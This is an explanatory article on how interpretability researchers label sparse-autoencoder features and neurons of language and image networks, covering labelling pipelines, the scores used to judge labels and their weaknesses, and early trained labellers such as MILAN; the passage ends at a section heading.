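# Training models to label the internal features of neural networks

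## What is a feature, and how does it usually get its label?

A feature is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers that interpretability researchers take to stand for one concept or pattern, and its label is a short description of that concept or pattern. In an illustration from Google DeepMind (2025), the feature for online scams and fraudulent emails is active on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam".

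A single language model can have millions of features, so language models write nearly all of the labels. Usually, a model receives texts on which a feature is active and describes what the texts have in common. A newer approach trains a model on features that already have labels, then uses it to label other features, often from their vectors (lists of numbers) alone.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

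A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Much of this research uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. It has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and about 8 billion parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. The numbers a model computes internally as it processes a particular text are called activations.

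Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes this stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. This makes it a natural place to look for the concepts a model is using.

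After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Training lowers this loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

### Why single neurons make poor units

A neuron is one of the intermediate values inside a feed-forward network, and it is the obvious unit to label. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

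The usual explanation is superposition. A network can use more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them along directions that are not at right angles to one another, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a team at Anthropic studied this in very small networks, for instance by training one to represent five features in two dimensions while varying how rarely the features occurred. Overlapping features interfere with each other when they are active together, but if only a few features are active on any one token, most of the possible interference doesn't occur.

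He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, break the superposition hypothesis into four assumptions: an activation is a combination of independent, interpretable features; each feature is a direction, and the activation's length along it gives the concept's strength; only a few features are active at a time; and there are more features than dimensions. They also cite counterexamples, including networks with non-linear representations. Superposition is best treated as a useful working model of neural networks.

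### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set, the dictionary. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

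The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix with one row per feature, adds a constant to each result and applies $\sigma$, which in the simplest version (the ReLU) replaces negative values with zero. This gives a list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each strength by that feature's decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. The decoder direction identifies the feature in activation space, and labellers that work from a vector typically take it as their input.

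Training minimises the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ while keeping the number of active features low. Some SAEs limit this number with a penalty term. He and colleagues keep only the 50 strongest features during training. Lieberum and colleagues combine a penalty with a learned threshold for each feature, and treat any strength below the threshold as zero.

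*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the crowding with three colours in two dimensions, and an SAE of that size is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the three features stand for dates, city names and program code, with decoder directions 120 degrees apart:

- dates: $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0)$
- city names: $\mathbf{d}_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87)$
- program code: $\mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$

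In this example, the encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows, with all constants at zero. A date of strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). Multiplying by the encoder rows gives 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU leaves (2, 0, 0), and the decoder reconstructs the activation perfectly as 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). A city name of strength 2 produces (−1, 1.73), which the encoder turns into (0, 2, 0). The raw coordinates are much harder to read because the first is non-zero for all three concepts, and the second is positive for cities and negative for code.

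If a date of strength 2 and a city name of strength 1 occur together, the activation is (1.5, 0.87). The encoder rows give 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the SAE outputs a date strength of 1.5 and a city strength of 0. Sparsity keeps this interference rare. Real networks also have far more dimensions, so their feature directions can be closer to perpendicular. When He and colleagues placed about 33,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine similarity between any two was 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Every pair in the example above has a cosine similarity of −0.5.

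Nothing in the training guarantees that an SAE feature matches a concept the network uses. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latents", which distinguishes what the SAE has learned from the concepts the network is thought to contain. When He and colleagues checked a sample of their features, about 10% had no discernible pattern, so those features may have no correct label.

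### The public dictionaries and Neuronpedia

Training good dictionaries takes so much computation and storage that most researchers reuse a handful of public releases. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

| Dictionary | Target model | Layers | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | about 33,000 or 131,000 |
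| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | all in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | about 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | all | about 16,000 to 1 million |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 19; 50 | 45,418; 61,521 (features with labels in later experiments) |

Llama Scope is a set of 256 SAEs, with two sizes for each of four positions in each of the 32 layers. *Llama Scope* reports that the residual-stream SAEs, which were trained on the base model, work about as well on the instruction-tuned version of Llama, except at the last layer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), one of the main studies of trained labellers, uses the larger residual-stream SAEs from this set.

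Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, has more than 400 SAEs in its main release and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), its successor, covers five sizes of the newer Gemma 3. It also provides transcoders for every layer of all five, while the first release had them only for the 2B model. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but approximate what a feed-forward network computes instead of reconstructing an activation.

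The interpretability company Goodfire built its SAEs on earlier work with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, whereas Llama Scope's training text came from a general corpus of web pages, books and code. Before release, Goodfire also removed harmful features and dead ones (those that never activate), about 30% of the 8B dictionary and 3.5% of the 70B one. An experiment on Goodfire features therefore uses a filtered set that leans towards chat. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) trained labellers on both Goodfire and Llama Scope features, and the feature counts in the table come from their paper, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*.

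Labels for many of these features are on Neuronpedia, an open platform where anyone can look up a feature, read its label and see the texts that activate it. It began in 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. By March 2025, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), it held more than 60 million features and 50 million explanations from 11 models, all free to download.

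Labels vary in quality and change over time. Neuronpedia labels feature 45033 of Goodfire's 70B dictionary "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres". A small Gemini model wrote that label, and the feature's page, which draws its examples from 10,000 chat excerpts, lists no score for it. In November 2025 Neuronpedia replaced many of the Gemma Scope labels, using a prompt designed for newer reasoning models. Two studies that both trained on "the Neuronpedia labels" may therefore have used different texts.

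### Labelling a feature from examples

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard procedure and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The OpenAI researchers collected texts on which a neuron was strongly active and gave GPT-4 the tokens with the neuron's activation on each, rescaled from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Next, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by comparing these predictions with the real values.

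Most of the explanations scored poorly. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that GPT-4 still explained neurons less well than people did. The low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves, since a polysemantic neuron has no single pattern to describe.

SAE features suit the procedure better. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labelled SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and found that they scored well above neurons. Their pipeline has four steps:

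1. They run 10 million tokens of web text through the target model and the SAE, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. For each feature they choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, put markers around the active tokens and list the strengths after each excerpt.
3. They give the excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with instructions to describe concisely what the texts have in common. The answer is the label.
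4. A language model then uses the label to pick out texts that activate the feature from texts that do not, which yields a score.

Using a stronger explainer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of Llama made little difference to the labels' scores, and both models' labels scored close to those written by a human. Asking Llama to reason before answering did not help much either. The choice of excerpts mattered more. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature does at lower strengths, while excerpts from the whole range could produce labels too vague to be useful.

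### Where the procedure falls short

Paulo and colleagues put the price of labelling a million features at $200, so cost, the complaint researchers raise most readily, is hardly prohibitive. The heavier burden is the first step, finding examples, because every new dictionary needs its own pass over a corpus that contains each feature's concept often enough. In a Gemma dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. Longer stretches of text reduced the share that was never active to 5%, so part of the problem was an artefact of the set-up. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that some features respond to data that is not public, and outsiders can hardly find examples for those.

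Labels also tend to be too broad. The Bills team noticed this earlier with neurons, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident. An example from the Paulo team shows the same problem with SAE features. The excerpts contain "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", which all involve going back, but the label begins with prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change in general and mentions return only as a frequent case. An explainer that sees only activating texts has no evidence of which similar texts leave the feature inactive. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) therefore tests labels against sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

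Finally, the procedure does not show what a feature does to the model's output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the activating texts would look the same in either case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and finance. When they amplified it, the model's output moved towards war. Both facts are needed to see that the feature promotes the idea of war in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

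One way to label a feature by its effect on the output is to multiply its vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, then pass the tokens with the highest and lowest scores to an explainer. This takes one matrix multiplication and no corpus. The resulting labels described a feature's effect on the output better than labels from examples did, but generally described the texts that activate it less well. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best. The success of the output-based labels is encouraging for labellers that work from a vector, because it shows that a feature's direction alone carries a good deal of information about its meaning.

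### Better procedures and learned methods

Some researchers have improved the procedure by letting a language model run experiments. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four explanations for a feature, writes a test text for each, measures whether the feature is active on it, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. Neuronpedia had labeled one feature as English negative contractions in "n't". In the tests, the feature was not active on "won't" or "don't", so *SAGE* replaced the label with one about "can't".

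Texts written from SAGE's labels activated their features far more often than texts written from the baseline labels. In one layer, the rates were 67% and 12%. SAGE's labels showed a smaller improvement in predicting activations on existing text, and in one layer they showed none. The comparison covers only ten features per layer, so the exact margins are not very reliable, but the gain on newly written texts appeared in every model and layer that Han and colleagues tested.

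SAGE does not train any models. GPT-5's weights stay the same as it labels features, as do those of the explainers in the Bills and Paulo pipelines. A labelling method is learned when researchers fit some of its parameters to existing labels, or to feedback on labels that the model proposes.

Pepper and colleagues pass a feature's decoder direction through a small trainable map into a frozen language model, then train the map to reduce the next-token loss on the words of the feature's existing label. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* fine-tunes the language model itself. Training can also use feedback instead of an existing label, by scoring proposed labels and working to raise the score.

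One of the Neuronpedia team's first experiments became a game in which players wrote explanations for neurons and a language model scored them. The team hoped to fine-tune models that could explain neurons accurately. According to Lin, the game collected more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, before the team closed it in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

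## How can one tell whether a label is right?

Nobody knows the correct label for most features, so researchers test a label by what a reader can do with it. A good label should let someone who has never seen the feature's activations predict where it is active, write text that activates it, or recognise its effect on the model's output. Each task gives a different score, and a language model usually takes the reader's place as the judge. The scores often disagree, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

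### Simulation: predicting the activation on every token

Simulation is the test that OpenAI used on GPT-2's neurons, with a language model predicting activations from the label alone. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$, where a bar stands for the average over all tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

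Suppose a feature for returning has activations (0, 0, 8, 2) on the words "We walked home again". The simulator might predict (0, 0, 10, 0) from the label "going home". The top of the fraction is then 55 and the two sums below it are 43 and 75, so the score is 55 / √(43 × 75), or about 0.97. From the broader label "movement and repetition", it might predict (0, 5, 5, 5), which scores 12.5 / √(43 × 18.75), or about 0.44. The broad label covers both active words, but it also covers "walked" and doesn't indicate that "home" matters most. The precise label misses "again", but its score drops only a little because the feature is weakly active there. Predictions of (0, 0, 1, 0) would also score 0.97, because the score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale.

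The choice of texts also affects the score. Most features are inactive on most text, so researchers usually combine the texts that activate a feature most strongly with some random ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures, including this score, can detect a bad label. They took concepts that matched a neuron and made them too narrow, by randomly removing half of the inputs to which the concept applied, or too broad, by adding random inputs until there were twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Correlation on an ordinary sample fell for more than 99% of neurons in both tests. On a mix of top-activating and random inputs, it fell for only 60% of neurons when the concept was made too broad.

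*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a label can get a higher score than it deserves on a mix of top-activating and random texts, because a simulator can do well just by telling the two kinds apart. For 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen replaced the simulator's prediction for each token with the true average activation of the whole text. These predictions contain no information about which words matter, yet they scored 0.29 on average, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

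Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that it costs $3,600 to $18,700 per 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, depending on the method, while detection costs about $590.

### Detection and fuzzing: sorting existing texts

Detection is the sorting test at the end of Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. Precision is the share of the judge's picks that activate the feature, and recall is the share of all activating texts that the judge picks. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

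Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate these measures with a neuron that is active on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" has perfect precision and recall. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.8. "Animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. F1 passed both of their tests, but recall by itself failed because it gives "animal" and "pet" the same score.

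However, even F1 can be too high for a broad label if the test contains too many activating texts. Paulo and colleagues tested features on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, although by their estimate less than 0.01% of the relevant text activates a given SAE feature. Suppose that a judge with a broad label accepts every activating text and 10% of the others. The label's F1 would be 0.95 in the balanced test, but in ordinary text the judge would accept about 1,000 wrong texts for every right one. The near-miss sentences that Ma and colleagues use can expose such labels without testing millions of texts.

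Fuzzing is a variant of detection in which some tokens in each text are marked and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Paulo and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Unfortunately, the number of marks in a text can reveal whether the text activates the feature. Chen reconstructed the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features and found that non-activating texts averaged 3.6 marks and activating texts 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks, not the label, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of text) of 97%, compared with 84% for the language models that had judged the same tests. Chen had given the rule the expected number of marks for non-activating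 texts, but a version without this information still reached 90% on 500 new features, compared with the language models' 84%.

The judges don't seem to have relied on the marks much. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the Llama judge's accuracy barely changed. Published rankings of dictionaries may therefore be sound, but a high fuzzing score is not enough to show that a label is good. Detection has no marks, so judges can't use this shortcut there.

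### Generation: writing new texts

Generation scoring starts from the label instead of a collection of texts. In the version Pepper and colleagues use, the target model writes very short conversations that fit the label and then processes them as input. A conversation is a hit if the labeled feature activates above zero anywhere in it, not counting the marker that opens every text. The hit rate is the share of conversations that are hits. Coverage is the share of features with at least one hit.

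This test suits labellers that work from a vector, since it needs no corpus, but it is lenient towards narrow labels. If a feature is active on all pets but is labelled "dogs", conversations about dogs will activate it every time, and the test will not reveal that cats activate it too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that all scores based on generated inputs share this weakness, because the generator produces only what the label mentions.

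A feature that is often active also produces hits by chance. Suppose it is active in 10% of short conversations, whatever their subject. An irrelevant label then has a hit rate of 10% and a 65% chance of at least one hit in ten conversations. Coverage is therefore a much weaker test than hit rate.

The input score of Gur-Arieh and colleagues adds a comparison. A language model writes five texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and five neutral texts that should not. The researchers take the feature's highest activation in each text, and the label passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the neutral five. This removes the advantage of features that are active on everything. But any difference is enough to pass, so a useless label for a frequently active feature will pass about half the time.

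### The output score: recognising a feature's effect

None of the scores described so far measures how a feature affects the model's output. For their output score, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the feature at four strengths while the target model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", which gives 12 short texts. They do the same for two other features chosen at random. A judge sees the label and the three sets of texts and picks the set that matches the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

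For residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, output-based labels passed 56% of the time on this score, a modest advantage over the 49% for labels from examples. A good label can also get a low output score if the amplification is too weak to show or strong enough to garble the text. And because the two alternatives are random features, a vague label may be enough to rule them out.

### Agreement with an existing label

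The test that takes the least compute is reference agreement, the share of features for which a judge finds that the new label matches an existing one. It doesn't use the target model. Reference agreement is a natural way to check whether a labeller has learned its training task, but it also rewards the labeller for reproducing mistakes in the teacher labels.

One of the Goodfire features that Pepper and colleagues held out shares its teacher label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", with 50 other features. Only 2% of conversations written from that label activate the feature. Their trained labeller suggested "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and every conversation written from this label activated it. A strict judge would still mark the new label wrong because it differs from the teacher's. They picked this example for its clarity, but it shows that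 a label that disagrees with the reference can be better than the reference.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) deals with this by screening the references first. A language model compares each existing label with marked examples of the feature's activity and rates how consistent they are, with instructions to be wary of vague wording such as "things", "terms" or "important words". Screening removes bad references but also leaves an easier set of features to test on.

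Researchers sometimes know the right label because of how they made the vector. A topic vector is the activation for a prompt about one topic minus the average activation over many topics, so a correct description should name that topic. Pepper and colleagues convert the description into an embedding, a vector that represents a text's meaning, and compare it with the embeddings of nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics. Recall@1 is the share of descriptions whose nearest topic is the right one, and recall@100 is the share with the right topic among the nearest hundred. These scores measure only how well a labeller handles topics, and many SAE features stand for grammar, formatting or single words.

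### Why detection and generation prefer different labels

Pepper and colleagues picture a typical feature as having a core of concepts that activate it reliably and a periphery of related concepts that activate it only sometimes. A label that includes the periphery tends to score better on detection, while one limited to the core tends to score better on generation.

Suppose a test mixes ten texts that activate a feature, two from its core and eight from its periphery, with ten random texts. Given a broad label, a judge accepts nine of the activating texts and one random text, so F1 is 0.9. Given a narrow label, the judge accepts only the two core texts, and F1 is 0.33. The narrow label does better when a model writes new texts from each label. Because it describes the core, nearly every text written from it activates the feature, while the broad label allows hundreds of subjects, most of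 which leave the feature inactive.

A label can score high on either F1 or hit rate and zero on the other. For one feature of Llama 3.3 70B, the candidate label "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" had an F1 of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero, while "Windows operating system release history and timeline" had an F1 of zero and a hit rate of 100%. This is one of the largest disagreements among 1,000 features, so it is little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

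Pepper and colleagues choose the best candidate label separately for each score, so the F1 and the hit rate they report for a method can belong to different labels. A method with a high F1 and a high hit rate may not have produced a single label that does well on both.

### The best of several candidates

Many labellers propose several labels for a feature and keep the one that scores best. This biases the winning score upward, because a label can win partly by luck. For example, if six labels all have a true hit rate of 50% and each is tested on ten conversations, the best of the six will score about 70% on average.

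Pepper and colleagues remove the bias by scoring twice. They generate six candidates per feature, score all of them using one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a test), and keep the winner. They then test the winner again with a different seed and use only the second score. In the example above, that score would average 50%, as it should. They do the same with the teacher labels, using either six copies or the original plus five paraphrases, so that every method has six attempts.

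They do not apply this procedure to two of their measures. For coverage, they keep the result from the original best-of-six runs, arguing that luck matters much less there. That is doubtful for features that are often active. In the earlier example of a feature active in 10% of conversations, six irrelevant labels with ten conversations each would almost certainly produce a hit. Since all methods get six attempts, this affects the level of coverage more than the comparison between methods.

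For topics, they report the candidate that ranks the right topic highest. Retrieval involves no randomness, but choosing this candidate requires knowing the right topic, and a user with an unfamiliar vector doesn't know it. In one case, recall@1 was 83% with one attempt and 94% with six. The single-attempt figure is the better guide to what such a user would get.

The same caution applies, less strongly, to SAE features. Rescoring with a second seed keeps selection from inflating the chosen label's score, but the label is still chosen by running the test, so someone who takes a labeller's first answer should expect a lower score.

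### Can the scores be trusted as measurements?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change when the features stay the same and only the testing procedure varies. They changed the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the labels, or the wording of the labels. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

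The main statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Detection was the most stable score overall. Its values for the two target models were 0.82 and 0.93 when only the wording of the labels changed, but fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when the draw of examples changed. Fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27 even for paraphrases, which suggests that it depends heavily on how a label is phrased.

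Average scores were much steadier. In one model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different corpora. It is therefore reasonable to compare two labellers by their average scores over hundreds of features, using the same texts for both. One label's score on a single sample of texts is only weak evidence about that label.

Labels may also score well even when there is nothing interesting to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In the larger models, labels for these features did about as well in fuzzing as labels for features of the trained model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the target model intact and froze parts of the SAE at random values (*Sanity Checks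 for Sparse Autoencoders*). The labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

These results are stronger evidence against SAEs than against the scores as tests of labels. Features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, and a label that names those tokens is correct. But a label can score highly even if its feature plays no part in the model's learned computation.

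Swapping labels between features checks whether the label contributes to a score at all. Chen did this in a simulation test on 49 GPT-2 features, using newly cut texts that did not reveal where the activation peak was. The average correlation was 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with the swapped ones.

### When many features share a label

All of these scores assess a feature on its own, or against a few random alternatives. A label can score well and still fail to identify the feature, because it fits many others equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this problem descriptive collision and measures it on 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled.

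The measure is the number of bits of information that a label provides about which feature it belongs to. With $N$ features, of which $n_a$ carry the label $a$, this is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the information needed to single out one feature, and the second is the information still missing after reading its label. For four features labelled "dates", "code", "plural nouns" and "plural nouns", singling out one feature takes 2 bits. The two features that share a label each leave 1 bit unresolved, which averages to 0.5 bits across all four, so the labels provide 1.5 of the 2 bits, or 75%.

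For the 722 features, the labels provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature, or 70%. Bits are logarithmic, so the missing 2.85 bits still leave a reader choosing among about seven features. There are only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features share theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" covers 101 features, so a labeller that always gave that answer would score 14% on an agreement test on this collection.

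The experts often knew more about a feature than its label conveys. In their notes on various "plural nouns" features, they mention algebra, scientific contexts and several languages, all of which the short label omits.

The 70% figure probably does not carry over to other collections. The most common labels in this collection concern singular and plural, animacy and gender, so many of the features were similar from the start. McCann also pools two models and many layers, while a user normally knows which layer a feature comes from. But the measure counts only identical wording, so it would treat "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural" as different labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to coincide even more often but did not measure this.

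McCann also proves that detection cannot reveal the problem when two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test texts. Any score that depends only on the label and on which texts activate the feature must be the same for both, since its inputs are identical. But this condition is strong. No description of activating texts could separate two such features, so we can infer little from the result about features that merely overlap.

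The choice of test texts determines whether a test detects a label that is too broad. Suppose that one feature is active on plural nouns in algebra, another on plural nouns in biology, and both have the label "plural nouns". If the test of the algebra feature includes biology texts, the judge will wrongly predict that the feature is active on their plural nouns, and the label's score will drop. A random sample contains few such texts, so in practice the shared label usually isn't penalized.

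McCann proposes two corrections. The first, which needs no new tests, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" becomes 0.009. However, a labeller could avoid the penalty by varying its wording, and the penalty also lowers the scores of labels for features that really are duplicates.

The second, discrimination scoring, is more convincing. For each feature, it finds neighbours, which are the features active on the most similar sets of texts, such as the eight closest. It then takes pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour. The judge reads the label and estimates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that does activate it gets the higher estimate, so a label that fits both features equally well scores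 about 0.5. McCann estimates that the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection scoring when it uses four pairs per neighbour, and has not yet tried it on real labels.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ran a related test on descriptions of groups of features. A judge read a group's description and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group from ten individual feature descriptions. It succeeded 67% of the time for groups that people had made and 81% for comparable groups that a language model had made. For random groups it succeeded 22% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing.

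## How were models first trained to write labels from examples?

The first models trained to write labels used the same evidence as a prompted language model, namely the inputs that most activate a neuron. Training changed only how the models described that evidence. MILAN, a 2022 system for networks that process images, learned from descriptions that people wrote. In 2024, the research lab Transluce trained an explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions that another language model wrote. Both systems labelled single neurons, not SAE features.

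### MILAN: learning from human descriptions

Earlier automatic methods for image networks chose each label from a fixed list. NetDissect (2017), for example, picked the listed concept whose location in the images best matched the regions where a neuron was active. If the neuron responded to something not on the list, it had no correct label. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) wanted labels written as open-ended text instead.

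They represented each neuron by the 15 images that activated it most, with the active region of each image highlighted. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarised in one sentence what the highlighted regions showed. Each of about 20,000 neurons received descriptions from three workers. The workers were paid eight cents per description, or about $5,000 for the full set of roughly 60,000. The neurons came from seven networks: two versions each of the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet152 and the image generator BigGAN, plus DINO, a vision transformer that had learned from images without labels.

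The captioning model has two parts. The first is an existing image classifier, separate from the network under study and kept frozen, which turns each of the 15 images into a vector drawn mainly from the highlighted region. The second is a small recurrent network that writes the description one word at a time, reweighting the 15 vectors before each word. The only information MILAN receives about the network under study is which images and regions activate the neuron, so it can label neurons in a new network without being redesigned.

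### Preferring specific descriptions

People often describe such images correctly but too generally. For one AlexNet neuron they wrote "text", although it responds specifically to text on screens. A captioning model that imitates them will do the same. Hernandez and colleagues therefore chose the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of highlighted images. The captioning model supplies the first probability. The second comes from a separate language model, trained only on the text of the human descriptions, and measures how common a description is for neurons in general. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the pointwise mutual information between description and images, which is high when the images make the description much more likely than it was before.

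Suppose the captioning model gives "text" a probability of 0.10 and "text on screens" 0.06, so "text" would score higher on the first term alone. If their general probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0001, the mutual information is log 5 ≈ 1.6 for "text" and log 600 ≈ 6.4 for "text on screens", so the more specific description scores higher.

The full penalty also applies to ordinary words such as "the", which led to ungrammatical descriptions, so Hernandez and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ to 0.2 and applied the formula only to the 50 best candidates from the captioning model. In the example, "text on screens" still has the higher score, −1.0 compared with −1.5.

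### Tests on unfamiliar networks

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their vectors in a language model and so gives some credit for paraphrases. They first left one network at a time out of training. MILAN averaged 0.35 over four networks, compared with 0.31 for the captioning model without the mutual-information step and 0.23 for NetDissect. The step raised the score on every network, though by only 0.01 on one of them. NetDissect was at a disadvantage because its labels are single words, while MILAN was trained on phrases like those in the test.

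Further experiments varied what was missing from the training data:

| New in the test | Training neurons | Test neurons | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | 90% of a network | the other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| Architecture | AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 |
| Architecture | ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Architecture | convolutional networks | vision transformer | 0.34 |
| Dataset | ImageNet (objects) | Places365 (scenes) | 0.30 |
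| Dataset | Places365 | ImageNet | 0.33 |
| Task | classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| Task | BigGAN | classifiers | 0.27 |

MILAN kept much of its accuracy in all of these tests. Its accuracy fell most when it labeled neurons from networks that performed a different task from those in its training data. Labels for BigGAN neurons scored about 0.50 when the training data included other neurons from the same network, but 0.34 when it included only neurons from classifiers. In the reverse test, the average score for classifier neurons fell from 0.37 to 0.27.

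The scores look low, but so does the agreement among annotators, whose descriptions of the same neuron had an average BERTScore of 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. This comparison is weak evidence that MILAN did better than people, because short, typical phrases may resemble many people's wording without being more accurate. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the annotators, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600.

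In some of its errors, MILAN simply misidentified unfamiliar material. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that responded to animals, food and instruments, and "similar color patterns" to one that responded to sea life. For a neuron that responded to crowds, it described the athletes nearby.

### Were MILAN's labels useful, and were they right?

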